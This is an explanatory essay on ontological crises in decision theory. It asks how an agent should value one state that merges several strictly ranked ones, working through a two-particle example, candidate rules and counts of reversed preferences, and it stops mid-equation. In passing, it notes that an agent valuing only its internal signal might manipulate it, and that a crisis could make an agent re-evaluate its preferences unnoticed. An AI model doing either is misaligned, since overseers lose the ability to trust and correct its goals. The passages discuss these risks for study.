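# How to Value One State That Replaces Several Strictly Ranked Ones

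## What it means for a new world model to merge ranked states

Decision theory describes what an agent wants with a utility function, which assigns a number to each state so that the agent prefers the option with the higher expected number. The states come from the agent's world model, which describes how the world can be and how one state follows another. As the agent learns, its world model changes, and sometimes two states that it had ranked one above the other turn out to be the same state. The agent then has two numbers for one state and needs a single number to act on.

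For an everyday example, suppose a reader would much rather have dined with Mark Twain than with Samuel Clemens, and then learns that "Mark Twain" was Clemens's pen name. Both dinners would have been the same one, and the reader's two opinions of it do not settle how good it would have been.

### Two particles in two boxes

The arithmetic is easier to follow in a toy world with two particles, 1 and 2, and two boxes, left and right. Each particle is in one of the boxes, so the agent's old world model has four states.

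| State | Where the particles are | Utility | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 left, 2 right | 10 | 0.1 |
| LL | both left | 6 | 0.3 |
| RR | both right | 3 | 0.2 |
| B | 2 left, 1 right | 0 | 0.4 |

The agent has a strict ranking of these states, meaning that no two are equally good: A, then LL, then RR, then B. A credence is the probability an agent gives to a state or a claim. The agent has not looked into the boxes, and its credences in the four states sum to 1.

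Utilities and credences together determine what the agent does. Leaving the boxes alone has an expected utility of 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 3 + 0.4 × 0 = 3.4. The agent would move both particles to the left box if it could do so without giving anything up, since LL is worth 6. It would refuse to move both to the right box, since RR is worth only 3.

These utilities determine choices between gambles as well as the ranking of states. An agent with these utilities is indifferent between LL for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, because both have an expected utility of 6. The zero point and the unit are arbitrary, because multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same constant to all of them, changes no choice. A utility of 5 therefore has meaning only in relation to other utilities, such as 6 and 3.

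One standard reason for describing agents this way is a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage. As *General agents contain world models* (2025) summarises it, an agent whose choices satisfy certain axioms of rationality behaves as if it were maximising expected utility relative to a world model. The theorem derives the utilities and beliefs jointly from the agent's behaviour, and the beliefs need not be true. So an agent can be rational in Savage's sense even if its utilities refer to distinctions that don't exist in the world.

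### The ontological crisis

An agent faces an ontological crisis when its utility function assigns numbers to states that its new world model does not contain. The name comes from writers who call a world model an ontology. De Blanc (2011) posed the problem for artificial agents in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. A programmer writes a utility function over an ontology they understand. The agent later comes to believe that a different ontology is more accurate, and its old goal may have no clear meaning in the new one.

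De Blanc gives the example of an agent that understands the world through classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. This goal depends on the movement of atoms, because temperature does. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may not appear in it at all. Someone or something then has to translate the goal into the new ontology before the agent can plan.

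An agent whose utility is defined entirely over its own sensory inputs would never face a merge, because the possible sequences of inputs stay the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc rejects this approach because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and any signal inside the agent is only a proxy for those effects. An agent that valued only the signal might also try to manipulate it.

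Wei Dai applied the problem to humans in December 2012, starting with the example of a robot that collects spare change around a house. The robot's model contains coins, furniture and people. When a prankster replaces it with a model based on particle physics, the utility function cannot process its new inputs and the robot crashes. Dai worried that human values have a similar problem. People's everyday models contain selves, other people and dumb matter as basic items, and their preferences seem to attach to those items, but physics has only particles and fields. In practice, people keep the everyday model and use physics when they need a prediction. Dai doubted that this would keep working in a world of copied or merged minds, and left open the possibility that no principled translation exists.

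For an artificial agent, such a crisis could end in something worse than a crash. *Ontological crisis*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, describes one case in which the agent can no longer comprehend the world at all and is therefore harmless, and another in which it re-evaluates its preferences and nobody notices until something goes wrong. Keeping an old goal intact may also put an agent at a disadvantage. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a forum essay of April 2026, argues that an agent devoted to paperclips would have to keep translating between basic physics and the everyday concept of a paperclip, and might lose out to competitors without that burden. The essay addresses which goals survive competition, but not what a correct translation would be.

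### The map from old states to new ones

In the running example, the crisis comes when the agent learns that the two particles are indistinguishable and that there is no fact about which is which. "1 left, 2 right" and "2 left, 1 right" are then two descriptions of one state, M, with one particle in each box. The new model has three states, M, LL and RR. Quantum physics counts the arrangements of identical bosons, a class of particles that includes photons, in the same way.

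A function f records what happened to each old state:

f(A) = M, f(B) = M, f(LL) = LL, f(RR) = RR.

The merged state M replaces several old states, and the surviving states LL and RR stay as they were. The old utility function is U, and the task is to find a new function v that gives every state in the new model a value. The obvious starting point for the surviving states is v(LL) = 6 and v(RR) = 3, since the agent has learned nothing that bears on their worth. The value of the merged state, v(M), still has to be determined.

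A merge is a change of world model that sends two or more old states to one new state. The opposite change is a split, in which one old state becomes several new ones. Most writing on ontological crises concerns splits, but whether a change is a merge or a split greatly affects how the old utilities can be used.

### Why a split lets the agent copy its utilities

In a split, each new state has exactly one ancestor, the old state it came from, so the agent can copy that ancestor's utility to the new state.

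Stuart Armstrong has stated this as a condition on reward functions, the counterpart of utility functions in machine learning. He considers an agent that moves to a refined model, one that covers everything the old model covered and is better by some standard, such as accuracy. A projection q takes new situations back to the old situations they correspond to, and every old situation has at least one new counterpart. If R is the old reward function, then a new reward function R* is a "refactoring" of R when

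R*(e) = R(q(e))

for every new situation e that has an old counterpart. In words, a new situation gets the reward of its ancestor.

For example, the ideal gas law describes a gas by its pressure, volume, temperature and amount. The more accurate van der Waals equations also account for how much room the molecules occupy, which differs from gas to gas. A litre of gas at standard temperature and pressure, which used to be one situation, is now several, such as a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen. The projection q discards the extra feature. An agent that valued the litre of gas at 4 can value the litre of nitrogen and the litre of oxygen at 4 each without changing any old preference.

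Copying is always possible in a split, but the result may not be what the agent would want. In 2013, Thomas Colthurst gave the example of an agent on a line of ten positions, numbered 0 to 9, where each position's utility is its number, so the agent wants to reach the far end. The agent then discovers that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99, with ten new positions inside each old one. Copying gives each new position the utility of the old one that contains it. Positions 90 to 99 therefore all have a utility of 9, and an agent at 90 has no reason to continue to 99.

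Colthurst would prefer a smooth utility function, such as x/10 at position x. To get such answers in general, he proposes that the agent start with a prior over utility functions that favours smooth, symmetrical and simple ones. The agent then picks the most probable function for which the utilities of the new positions inside each old one average to the old utility. The function x/10 meets this requirement once 0.45 is subtracted, which changes no preferences. The requirement is looser than Armstrong's because it fixes only the average over the new states that replace an old one, and lets the agent value those states differently.

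The refactoring condition also doesn't cover new situations that have no old counterpart. Suppose an agent was rewarded for each red object, in a setting where every red object was a smooth cube and counting smooth objects gave the same total. A red, furry cube would add to the first count but not the second, yet both counts fit the old rewards. Armstrong calls this "splintering", meaning that the old reward function has no unique natural extension to the new model.

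### Why copying fails in a merge

In a merge the agent has no acceptable answer of that kind. Turn the refactoring condition round, so that it uses the map f from old states to new ones, and it requires

v(f(s)) = U(s)

for every old state s. For s = A this gives v(M) = 10. For s = B it gives v(M) = 0. No function can do both. Copying across a merge works only when the old states that become one already had the same utility, and in that case there was no strict ranking to worry about.

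Mapping the new states back to the old ones does not help, because a projection q would have to send M to A or to B, and nothing in the new model favours either. A function from three new states to four old ones also leaves at least one old state without a counterpart, so a merge is not what Armstrong calls a refinement. De Blanc also composes the old utility function with a map from new states to old, but his map may return a probability distribution over old states, so it can at least assign M a value. His worked example, a corridor of four places that turns out to have five, is not a merge.

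How much this matters depends on which states merge. In the reverse of Colthurst's line example, a hundred positions turn out to be ten. Each new position has ten ancestors, whose utilities lie within 9 of one another, and every ancestor of a higher position has a higher utility than every ancestor of a lower one. The ten positions therefore stay in their old order whichever value the agent picks from each range. The two particles are a harder case because the merge joins the best state to the worst, with LL and RR between them. The old utilities of A and B are consistent with M being the best state in the new model (a value above 6), the worst (below 3), or in the middle (between 3 and 6).

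### What recent work covers

Work from 2025 and 2026 on carrying values from one world model to another deals mostly with states that split or worlds that grow. Decision theorists call it "awareness growth" when an agent thinks of new possibilities. Under reverse Bayesianism, a leading principle for such cases, the agent keeps the relative likelihoods of the possibilities it already knew. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), one of the key axioms behind this principle is that an agent's preferences about risks do not vary with its awareness. This axiom is reasonable when all the old outcomes remain, but it cannot hold when A and B merge into M, because a gamble that favours A and a gamble that favours B both become M for certain.

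The most developed recent treatment of values is that of London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*. They study an agent that takes a coarsely described act and distinguishes two ways of carrying it out. In their example an arborist and a baker quarrel over a rare orange, until they see that "divide the orange" covers a division in which the arborist gets the seeds and the baker gets the rind. London and Mohseni require that the agent's present utility for the coarse act equal what it expects the act to be worth after reflection:

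U₀(act) = E[q·u₁ + (1 − q)·u₂]

Here u₁ and u₂ are the utilities of the two finer acts, q is the probability of the first given that the agent performs the coarse act, and E is the expectation over what reflection might reveal. From this they prove that reflection has positive expected value if it does not itself reduce utility and might reveal a difference between the finer acts. This is because the agent can choose the better act after reflecting. For example, if an act worth 5 divides into equally likely versions worth 8 and 2, the agent can choose the version worth 8.

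A merge removes such a choice. An agent that believed it could bring about A rather than B finds that it can only bring about M. The right-hand side of the equation has the form of credence weighting, but London and Mohseni use it to constrain what an agent expects from a split. They extend Richard Bradley's earlier account of awareness growth, which likewise has operations for adding possibilities and for dividing them, but none for joining two.

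*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a result that comes close to identifying in advance which concepts are safe from merging. It compares two models that make the same predictions about what an agent can observe but use different hidden variables to explain them, and gives conditions that guarantee a variable in one model is a function of the variables in the other. Roughly, each part of the observations must be enough to determine the variable, and the variable must account for everything the parts have in common. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets both conditions, because it can be determined from any large chunk of the gas, and once it is known, the chunks carry no further information about one another. If an old concept meets these conditions, each state of the new model determines its value, so the agent can copy any utility that depends only on that concept.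 The result translates concepts rather than utilities, and it does not cover what an agent should do when the guarantee fails, as it does for "which particle is on the left".

*Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) treats such losses as normal. It describes a map that converts one subject's representation of a state into a form another subject's world model can process, and notes that in general no such map preserves every feature. The map does not transfer values directly, so it does not give a number for M.

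The closest thing to a merge in this literature is in the slightly older *Coarse Descriptions and Cautious Preferences* (Piermont and Pivato, 2024), though it involves no change of world model. Piermont and Pivato study people who choose between verbal descriptions such as "apple" and "banana", each of which covers items of very different quality. A cautious chooser judges a description by the worst item it could refer to. Like M, each description puts one label in place of several utilities. But a bruised apple and a ripe one are still different apples, and the chooser will find out on delivery which one it is, whereas no later observation will show that M was really A.

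### The candidate rules

None of these works contains a rule designed for merges, so the candidates are simple operations on two numbers, along with the option of doing nothing. In the running example, they give the following results.

| Rule | How it treats 10 and 0 | Value of M | New order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight averaging | takes the plain mean, (10 + 0) / 2 | 5 | LL, M, RR |
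| Credence weighting | takes the mean weighted by prior credence, (0.1 × 10 + 0.4 × 0) / (0.1 + 0.4) | 2 | LL, RR, M |
| Maximum | keeps the higher utility | 10 | M, LL, RR |
| Minimum | keeps the lower utility | 0 | LL, RR, M |
| Discarding | drops both utilities | none of its own | LL, RR, with M unplaced |

The credences in the second row are the ones the agent held before it adopted the new model. The new model may have its own probabilities, but these give the likelihood of M and don't determine how to divide it between two states that no longer exist. Under discarding, the agent gives up its preference between A and B and, if it needs a value for M, must base it on something other than their old utilities.

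## Checking whether the states have really merged

Every rule in the table above gives up some of the old preferences, so the agent should first make sure that it needs one. If A and B are still different states but the agent treats them as a single state worth 5, it has no reason to pick A over B. Each time it gets B when it could have had A, it loses 10 by its original utilities.

Before applying a rule, the agent can check whether the states still differ under another description, whether the difference does not exist or is only hidden, which test was used to judge them the same, and how sure it is of the new model.

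### Differences in history, origin or place

A woman values a glass of water from the spring in her grandmother's village at 8 and a glass of tap water at 2, and she believes that their chemistry differs. A chemist then shows her that the two have exactly the same composition. In a model that describes water only by its composition, they are one state, so she seems to need one value for it.

The samples still come from different sources. If she describes each glass by its composition and its origin, her new model contains the states (W, spring) and (W, tap), where W is the composition they share. She can still value these at 8 and 2, since she has given up a belief about chemistry and not any of her preferences.

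Whether she should restate her preference this way depends on why she had it. If she liked the spring water because it came from the village, the restatement captures what she cared about. If she thought it was good for her health, then 8 and 2 were estimates of what each water would do to her. Her utilities for being well or ill have not merged, so she can work out the effects again. She faces a real merge only if she valued the supposed chemical difference for its own sake. One way to find out is to ask how she would have ranked the waters, before the chemist's visit, if someone had given the tap water the special composition.

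The reason for keeping two states apart matters because their histories nearly always differ in some way. Vanessa Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) studies reward functions that depend on an agent's past actions and observations as well as on the present state of its environment, and calls them "semi-instrumental". They have two drawbacks. An agent that forgets its history may never be able to estimate the reward again, just as the woman could not tell her bottles apart if the labels fell off. Also, for any behaviour, someone can construct a semi-instrumental reward function that makes it optimal. An agent that accepted every historical difference as a reason to keep two states apart could therefore defend any preference, including ones it never had.

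In the running example, the new model can contain both "one particle in each box, left box filled first" and "one particle in each box, right box filled first". Replacing A with the first and B with the second would create a new preference that reuses the old numbers, because the agent assigned 10 to A however A came about. The agent can't use location to distinguish A from B either, since both have one particle in each box.

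### Differences that are real but hidden

"Indistinguishable" can mean that there is no fact about which particle is which, as the running example assumes, or that the particles carry labels that no instrument can read. If the labels are hidden, A and B are still two states and have not merged. An agent that finds one particle in each box then gives A a probability of 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2 and B a probability of 0.8, so its expected utility is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 0 = 2. Credence weighting gives M the same value, but with hidden labels the agent needs no special rule, because 2 is the ordinary expected utility over A and B.

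Observation sometimes provides evidence about which of these is true. If the labels exist and all four arrangements are equally likely, the agent should find one particle in each box half of the time. If there are only three states and they are equally likely, it should do so a third of the time. Identical bosons in thermal equilibrium, shared between two states of equal energy, are found one in each state a third of the time at high temperature. This is evidence against hidden labels, but it doesn't rule them out, because the four labeled arrangements might not be equally likely.

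An agent can coherently care about a hidden difference but may be unable to learn how to act on it. Kosoy's example has a starting state with a reward of 1/2, a good state with a reward of 1 and a bad state with a reward of 0. The agent has two actions, plus and minus, and considers two hypotheses. Under one, plus always leads to the good state and minus to the bad state, and under the other, the reverse is true. The agent knows the reward of each state, and it can never do irreversible damage because it can switch actions at any step, but it receives the same observation whatever happens.

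This agent never gets any evidence about which hypothesis is true, and the best action under one is the worst under the other. If it starts with equal credence in both, every policy has an expected reward of 1/2 per step. An agent that knew the truth would get 1 at every step after the start. If each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the expected totals are 5 for this agent and 9.5 for the informed one, and experience never narrows the gap.

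Kosoy distinguishes this from merely not seeing a result. A donor to a malaria charity may never learn whom she helped, but someone could go and measure those people's health. In the earlier example, no experiment would reveal the reward. Kosoy proposes assigning rewards to what she calls instrumental states, rather than to states that are "just abstract labels in a model". An instrumental state specifies the probability of every sequence of observations under every policy the agent could follow. If two states give the same probabilities under all policies, they are the same instrumental state and must have the same reward.

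She adds a condition for mixtures. If θ and θ′ are instrumental states, p is a probability and R is the reward function, then

R(pθ + (1 − p)θ′) = pR(θ) + (1 − p)R(θ′).

The mixture on the left is a state that behaves exactly like a lottery between θ and θ′. Since no experiment can distinguish it from the lottery, it must have the same value. With rewards of 10 and 0 and p = 0.3, for example, that value is 3.

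Kosoy proves that every continuous reward function of this kind has a matching experiment, in which the agent follows some policy that is certain to end and scores the resulting history. The expected score equals the reward of the agent's starting state. Running the experiment may do damage. Kosoy imagines a paperclip-maximising agent that uses levers to bend metal inside a shuttered box. Opening the shutter shows the agent what it has made, but also ruins the machinery. The agent therefore has to keep the shutter closed most of the time, but it can still care about the paperclips it doesn't see.

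If the agent in the running example adopted this remedy, and no experiment could separate A from B, it could no longer value them at 10 and 0. But the remedy doesn't supply a replacement value. Kosoy discusses how to extend a reward function from one ontology to all of them, such as by choosing the extension with the shortest description, and leaves the question to future research. She notes that the original rewards may first have to satisfy some constraints. The simplest way to violate them is to assign different rewards to two states with identical observable consequences, so the agent would have to settle the value of M before extending its reward function.

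The obvious objection is that people seem to care about things they could never detect. A man may want his friend's affection to be sincere even if a perfect pretence would always look the same to him. On the desire-satisfaction theory of a good life, which *Hidden Desires* defends, a desire is satisfied if and only if its object obtains, whether or not the person finds out. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a forum post of April 2025, proposes defining an AI's rewards over which computations take place anywhere in the universe. The AI's own observations would then have no special role, and the aim is for it to care about people regardless of how much it observes them.

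The objection is stronger when the agent can die, a case that *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* discusses. A bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet with its body to save someone. Suppose the formalism represents death by a single observation that the robot receives from then on. Then dying to save the person and dying for nothing lead to the same instrumental state, with the same reward, and the robot has no reason to prefer the first. Kosoy could allow many "dead" states that look alike and have different rewards, but only by giving up the guarantee that the agent learns to act well. She hopes to recover a guarantee by having the agent rely on an outside adviser, and leaves the proof for later.

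The bodyguard case suggests that the remedy is too strong as an account of what an agent may value. The robot will never see the outcome of its sacrifice, but it can have excellent evidence about what bullets do and what stops them. The agent with the plus and minus actions has no evidence of any kind. Kosoy's example therefore shows a limit on learning, not that the good and bad states are one state. If the agent's new model still distinguishes A from B, the agent should keep both utilities and take expectations, even if it will never know which state it is in.

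### The test that led to the merge

An agent may believe that two states have merged because they passed some formal test of sameness. In reinforcement learning, where agents learn from rewards, the standard test is bisimulation. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, defines it for Markov decision processes, which are models in which each action in each state yields a reward and leads to further states with fixed probabilities. A bisimulation sorts the states into groups. Two states s and t can be in the same group only if, for every action a,

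r(s, a) = r(t, a), and

P(G | s, a) = P(G | t, a) for every group G.

A bisimulation can group two states only if they yield the same immediate reward and have the same chance of leading into each group. If the agent's utilities serve as the rewards, A yields 10 and B yields 0, so no bisimulation can group them, however similar they are otherwise.

The bisimulation metric is a graded version of the test that gives the distance between two states. For each action, it computes a weighted sum of the gap between the two states' rewards and a measure of how much their next-state distributions differ. The distance is the largest of these sums. If the reward gap has a weight of 1, A and B are at least 10 apart. The distance is zero only for states that pass the exact test.

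So if a bisimulation merged A and B, whoever computed it used a different reward function. *Causal Dynamics Learning* shows one way this can happen.

*Causal Dynamics Learning for Task-Independent State Abstraction* (2022) points out that a robot that builds its bisimulation for the task of opening door A tracks only door A and cannot use the result to open door B. The robot treats two states that differ only in whether door B is open as one state, even if its owner cares a great deal about door B.

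In the extreme case, the reward is zero everywhere the agent has been. *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics* (2021) proves that the agent can then put every state into a single group and still pass the test, because all the rewards are equal and the chance of moving into the only group is always 1. An agent that grouped its states before it had received any reward could therefore have merged A and B, along with LL and RR. In the paper's experiment with a simulated combination lock, where rewards are rare, the learner that used bisimulation failed at every length of lock, including the shortest, which took five steps.

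Other tests compare only predictions, not rewards. *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (Brodu, 2011) describes "causal states", each of which groups all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. Two pasts in a group may have differed, but no new observation can reveal the difference. If the woman's two bottles lose their labels and nothing else records which is which, their pasts fall into one causal state.

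This loses nothing for the decisions Brodu considers, because his utility function compares a predicted future with the actual one. In his example, someone decides whether to leave equipment outdoors, and gains 1 if the weather is sunny and loses 2 if it rains. Any two pasts that give the same forecast also give the same best decision and the same expected utility. A preference about the past, or about a hidden fact, can be lost, because it may distinguish between pasts that give the same forecast. de Blanc's method for translating between ontologies carries a similar risk. It fits the map to the two models' transitions and sensor readings without using utilities, so it can treat A and B alike however much their utilities differ.

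The result also depends on what the test has to predict. *Learning Markov State Abstractions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) warns that a learner trained only to predict its own next abstract state can map every state to the same point, so that its predictions are always correct but useless. *AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) treats world models as interchangeable if they give the same probabilities of outcomes for every sequence of actions, and it allows an outcome to include a reward signal. A and B can merge if outcomes are only observations, but not if each outcome also includes a signal of 10 or 0. In that case the agent can tell A from B by the signal, so the particles were never indistinguishable to it.

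Neither kind of test can settle whether A and B are really one state. Bisimulation identifies the states an agent can treat alike for a given goal. It takes the goal as given, so it cannot reveal that the goal depends on a distinction that doesn't exist, and an agent that relied on this test would never merge A and B. A prediction test can show that a distinction doesn't help with forecasting, but the distinction may still be real. Engineers often merge states to make planning easier. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car, which need not track the positions of leaves on nearby trees. The leaves still have positions, and someone who cares about those positions has no reason to stop caring.

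### Remaining doubt about the new model

An agent is rarely certain of a new model. de Blanc expects that in practice an agent would spread its credence over many ontologies, with a utility function for each. Suppose the agent in the running example has a credence of 0.99 in the new model and 0.01 in the old one. It can press a green button or a red button. According to the old model, green produces A and red produces B. According to the new model, both produce M. If v is the value of M, the expected utilities are

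green: 0.99v + 0.01 × 10 = 0.99v + 0.1

red: 0.99v + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99v.

Green is better by 0.1 whatever v is. The agent can keep choosing A over B without deciding what M is worth. If the old model turns out to be right, the agent will have chosen well.

The calculation assumes that utilities in the two models are on the same scale. The surviving states set that scale here, because LL is worth 6 and RR is worth 3 in both models, and two fixed values determine a zero point and a unit. If no states had survived, the agent would have no obvious way to compare gains in the old model with gains in the new one, so the figure of 0.1 would be meaningless.

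Even with a common scale, this approach has some odd results. Whenever two options are equally good in the new model, the old model alone determines the choice, even if the agent's credence in it is one in a billion. If pressing green loses the agent 0.09 more than pressing red, it still presses green, and after a thousand presses it has lost an extra 90 over a difference that it is 99% sure does not exist. Other discredited models can also affect the choice. Suppose the agent has a credence of 0.001 in a third model, in which B is better than A by 200. That model adds 0.001 × 200 = 0.2 in favour of red, which outweighs the 0.1 in favour of green, even though the agent considers the third model only a tenth as likely as the old one.

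Large stakes cause more serious trouble, because the old model can then change the agent's choice even when the new model ranks one option above the other. Suppose the old utility of A had been 10,000 and M is worth 0. Pressing green has an expected utility of 0.01 × 10,000 = 100, so the agent prefers it to LL, which is worth 6 in both models. It gives up a certain benefit for a state that it is almost sure does not exist separately. It would do this at any credence in the old model above 0.0006, compared with 0.6 if A had its original utility of 10. If the old model contained something the agent valued above any amount of everything else, even the smallest credence in that model would be enough to determine its choices.

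The agent could prevent this by ignoring any model whose credence falls below some threshold. But once the old model's credence falls below that threshold, the preference for A over B disappears, and the agent faces its original problem again.

More importantly, residual credence helps only with choices between A and B. Suppose the agent has the original utilities and can either press a button or have LL. That choice depends on the value of M, and the candidate rules assign M different values.

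| Rule | Value of M | Green | Red | LL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight averaging | 5 | 5.05 | 4.95 | 6 |
| Credence weighting | 2 | 2.08 | 1.98 | 6 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 | 9.9 | 6 |
| Minimum | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 6 |

Green beats red in every row, but it beats LL only under the maximum rule. The remaining doubt changes the choice between green and LL only if v is between about 5.96 and 6. Outside that range, the agent chooses as it would if it were certain of the new model, and it still needs a value for M.

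De Blanc suggests combining uncertainty about models with uncertainty about states by using one large model in which only some states have utilities. In the running example, this model would have seven states: A, LL, RR and B as the old model describes them, and M, LL and RR as the new one does. The agent already has utilities for all of them except M, which has 0.99 of the credence assigned to the new model.

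## What every rule must lose

Suppose the agent has made these checks and concluded that A and B are one state. It then has to give up its preference for A over B, whichever rule it uses. The proof takes two lines:

f(A) = f(B) = M, so

v(f(A)) = v(M) = v(f(B)).

This holds for every function v on the states of the new model, so no v can rank the state that replaces A above the state that replaces B.

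The proof does not apply to an agent that has good reason to describe states by their history as well, because that agent would have a different map f. The proof also does not show that an agent is worse off for losing its preference for A over B. If the agent is certain of the new model, it has no further use for that preference, because none of its options leads to A rather than B. The proof leaves open what happens to the agent's other preferences, such as A over LL or LL over B, and this is where the rules differ.

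### Counting the reversed comparisons

The old ranking contains six comparisons: A over LL, A over RR, A over B, LL over RR, LL over B and RR over B. Merging A and B erases the comparison between them. The agent can keep LL over RR by leaving the utilities of those two states unchanged. The other four comparisons each involve one merged state and one surviving state.

The agent used to prefer A to LL and LL to B. In the new model, M replaces both A and B, so both preferences become comparisons between M and LL. If M is worth more than LL, the agent keeps its preference for A over LL and reverses its preference for LL over B. If M is worth less, it keeps the second preference and reverses the first. The same goes for RR, so as long as M is not tied with either state, the agent reverses one preference involving LL and one involving RR.

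The argument works for any number of surviving states. Suppose that A ranked above B, that k surviving states ranked strictly between them, and that v(M) lies between U(B) and U(A) but does not equal the value of any surviving state. For each state S in between, the new values reverse exactly one of two comparisons, A over S or S over B, so they reverse k comparisons in total. They reverse no comparisons with surviving states that ranked above A or below B.

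Valuing M outside the range from U(B) to U(A) never helps. If M ranks above a state that was above A, the agent reverses that state's comparisons with both A and B. The running example has no states outside that range, because A was the best and B the worst, so k is 2 even if the agent values M at 1,000. Changing the values of LL and RR doesn't help either, since M would still have to be above or below each of them.

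The rules therefore reverse the same number of comparisons, but not the same ones.

| Rule | Value of M | Reversed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight averaging | 5 | A over LL, RR over B | A over RR, LL over B |
| Credence weighting | 2 | A over LL, A over RR | LL over B, RR over B |
| Maximum | 10 | LL over B, RR over B | A over LL, A over RR |
| Minimum | 0 | A over LL, A over RR | LL over B, RR over B |

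Discarding reverses no comparisons while M is unranked, but it loses all four. If the agent later values M on some other basis, it is back to two reversals, unless the new value produces a tie.

Picturing the old ranking as a row (A, LL, RR, B) also shows why the count is always k. Two states can become one only if they are next to each other. Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024) define the Kendall distance between two rankings as the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring items that turns one into the other. Bringing A and B together takes two swaps. The minimum rule moves A down past LL and RR, the maximum rule moves B up past RR and LL, and equal-weight averaging moves each of them one step.

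If the agent sets v(M) = 6, it becomes indifferent between M and LL. This avoids a reversal, but the agent loses both A over LL and LL over B as strict preferences. (It still reverses RR over B.) Whether this is an improvement depends on how bad a tie is compared with a reversal. The Kemeny distance, a standard measure for rankings that allow ties, counts a tie as half a reversal, so the two ties are as bad as the reversal they replace. Can and Storcken (2018) show in *A re-characterization of the Kemeny distance* that only this measure satisfies four fairly mild conditions, one of which is that the names of the items don't matter. But an agent that tolerates indifference and hates contradicting itself could reasonably count a tie as less than half a reversal, and would then prefer v(M) = 6 to v(M) = 5.

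### When no state ranks between the merged ones

If no surviving state ranks between A and B, then k is 0. Every value from U(B) to U(A) gives the same ranking of states, and the agent reverses no rankings. For example, if the agent had valued B at 7 instead of 0, M would be the best state under every rule in the table, followed by LL and RR.

The agent's choices between gambles could still depend on the rule. With B at 7, equal-weight averaging gives M a value of 8.5, credence weighting 7.6, the maximum 10 and the minimum 7. Suppose the agent must choose between LL for certain and a coin toss between M and RR. The coin toss is worth (v(M) + 3)/2, which is more than LL's value of 6 only if v(M) is above 9. The agent therefore takes the coin toss under the maximum rule and LL under the other three.

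An argument like the two-line proof applies to gambles. With the original utilities, a gamble that gave A with probability p and B otherwise was worth 10p. In the new model, every one of these gambles gives M for certain, so they must all be worth the same. If M is worth x, only the gamble with p = x/10 keeps its old value. Equal-weight averaging preserves the value of the gamble with p = 0.5, and credence weighting preserves the value of the gamble with p = 0.2. Taking the maximum preserves the value of A, and taking the minimum preserves the value of B.

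### Three merged states and the median

With three merged states, the rules no longer tie. Suppose the old model also contained a state C, worth 1, and that A, C and B all turn out to be M. The merge erases the three comparisons among them and leaves six, each between a merged state and a surviving one.

| Rule | Value of M | Reversed comparisons | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 10 | LL and RR over C, LL and RR over B | 4 |
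| Equal-weight averaging | 3.67 | A over LL, RR over C, RR over B | 3 |
| Median | 1 | A over LL, A over RR | 2 |
| Minimum | 0 | A over LL, A over RR | 2 |

The minimum does well here only because two of the three merged states were near the bottom. If C had been worth 9, the minimum would have reversed four comparisons, and the other three rules would have reversed two each. No value ever reverses fewer comparisons than the median.

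To prove this, take any surviving state S. Let a be the number of merged states that ranked above S, and b the number that ranked below it. If the agent values M above S, it reverses b comparisons, and if it values M below S, it reverses a. It reverses the fewest comparisons by putting M on the same side of S as most of the merged states.

When the number of merged states is odd, the median is on the same side of S as most of them. More than half of the merged states are worth at least as much as the median, so if the median is above S, most of them are too. The same reasoning applies when the median is below S. This holds for every surviving state at once, so no other value can have a lower total of lost comparisons. A tie with S would lose all a + b comparisons, and even at half weight that is never less than the smaller of a and b.

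When the number of merged states is even, there are two middle utilities, and any value between them does equally well. With only two merged states, the middle utilities are U(A) and U(B), so every value in the range is a median. This is why all the rules did equally well in the running example.

Another argument for the median involves no counting. *Ranking Sets of Objects*, a survey by Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), reports a theorem by Nitzan and Pattanaik about how to use a ranking of things to rank sets of those things. If there are at least six things, a few axioms imply that every set is exactly as good as its median member, or as its two middle members if the set has an even number of members.

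The proof relies on symmetry. Suppose that three things together were better or worse than the middle one alone. One axiom requires the same ranking for any other three things, because only their order matters. Another requires the opposite ranking when the order is reversed. But reversing the order leaves the same thing in the middle, so the ranking would have to both change and stay the same, which is impossible. The three together must therefore be as good as the middle one. Under a further axiom, adding one thing better than all the rest and one thing worse than all the rest to each of two sets doesn't change which set is better. This extends the conclusion to five things, seven and so on. For a merge of only two states, the theorem implies only that the pair is as good as itself, which doesn't help to value M.

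### Whether reversals are the right thing to count

Counting reversals treats them all alike, although the agent may have cared much more about one comparison than another. One remedy is to add up the utility gaps between the states whose order the agent reverses. In the original example with two merged states, equal-weight averaging reverses A over LL, a gap of 4, and RR over B, a gap of 3, for a total of 7. The total is 6 + 3 = 9 for the maximum, and 4 + 7 = 11 each for the minimum and credence weighting.

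With three merged states, the median loses its advantage. It reverses only two comparisons, but their gaps total 11, while averaging reverses three whose gaps total 4 + 2 + 3 = 9.

This is no accident of the numbers. Let S have utility s, and let u₁, …, uₙ be the utilities of the merged states. Putting M above S costs the sum of s − uᵢ over the merged states that were below S. Putting M below S costs the sum of uᵢ − s over those that were above. Putting M above S is cheaper exactly when

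(u₁ − s) + … + (uₙ − s) > 0,

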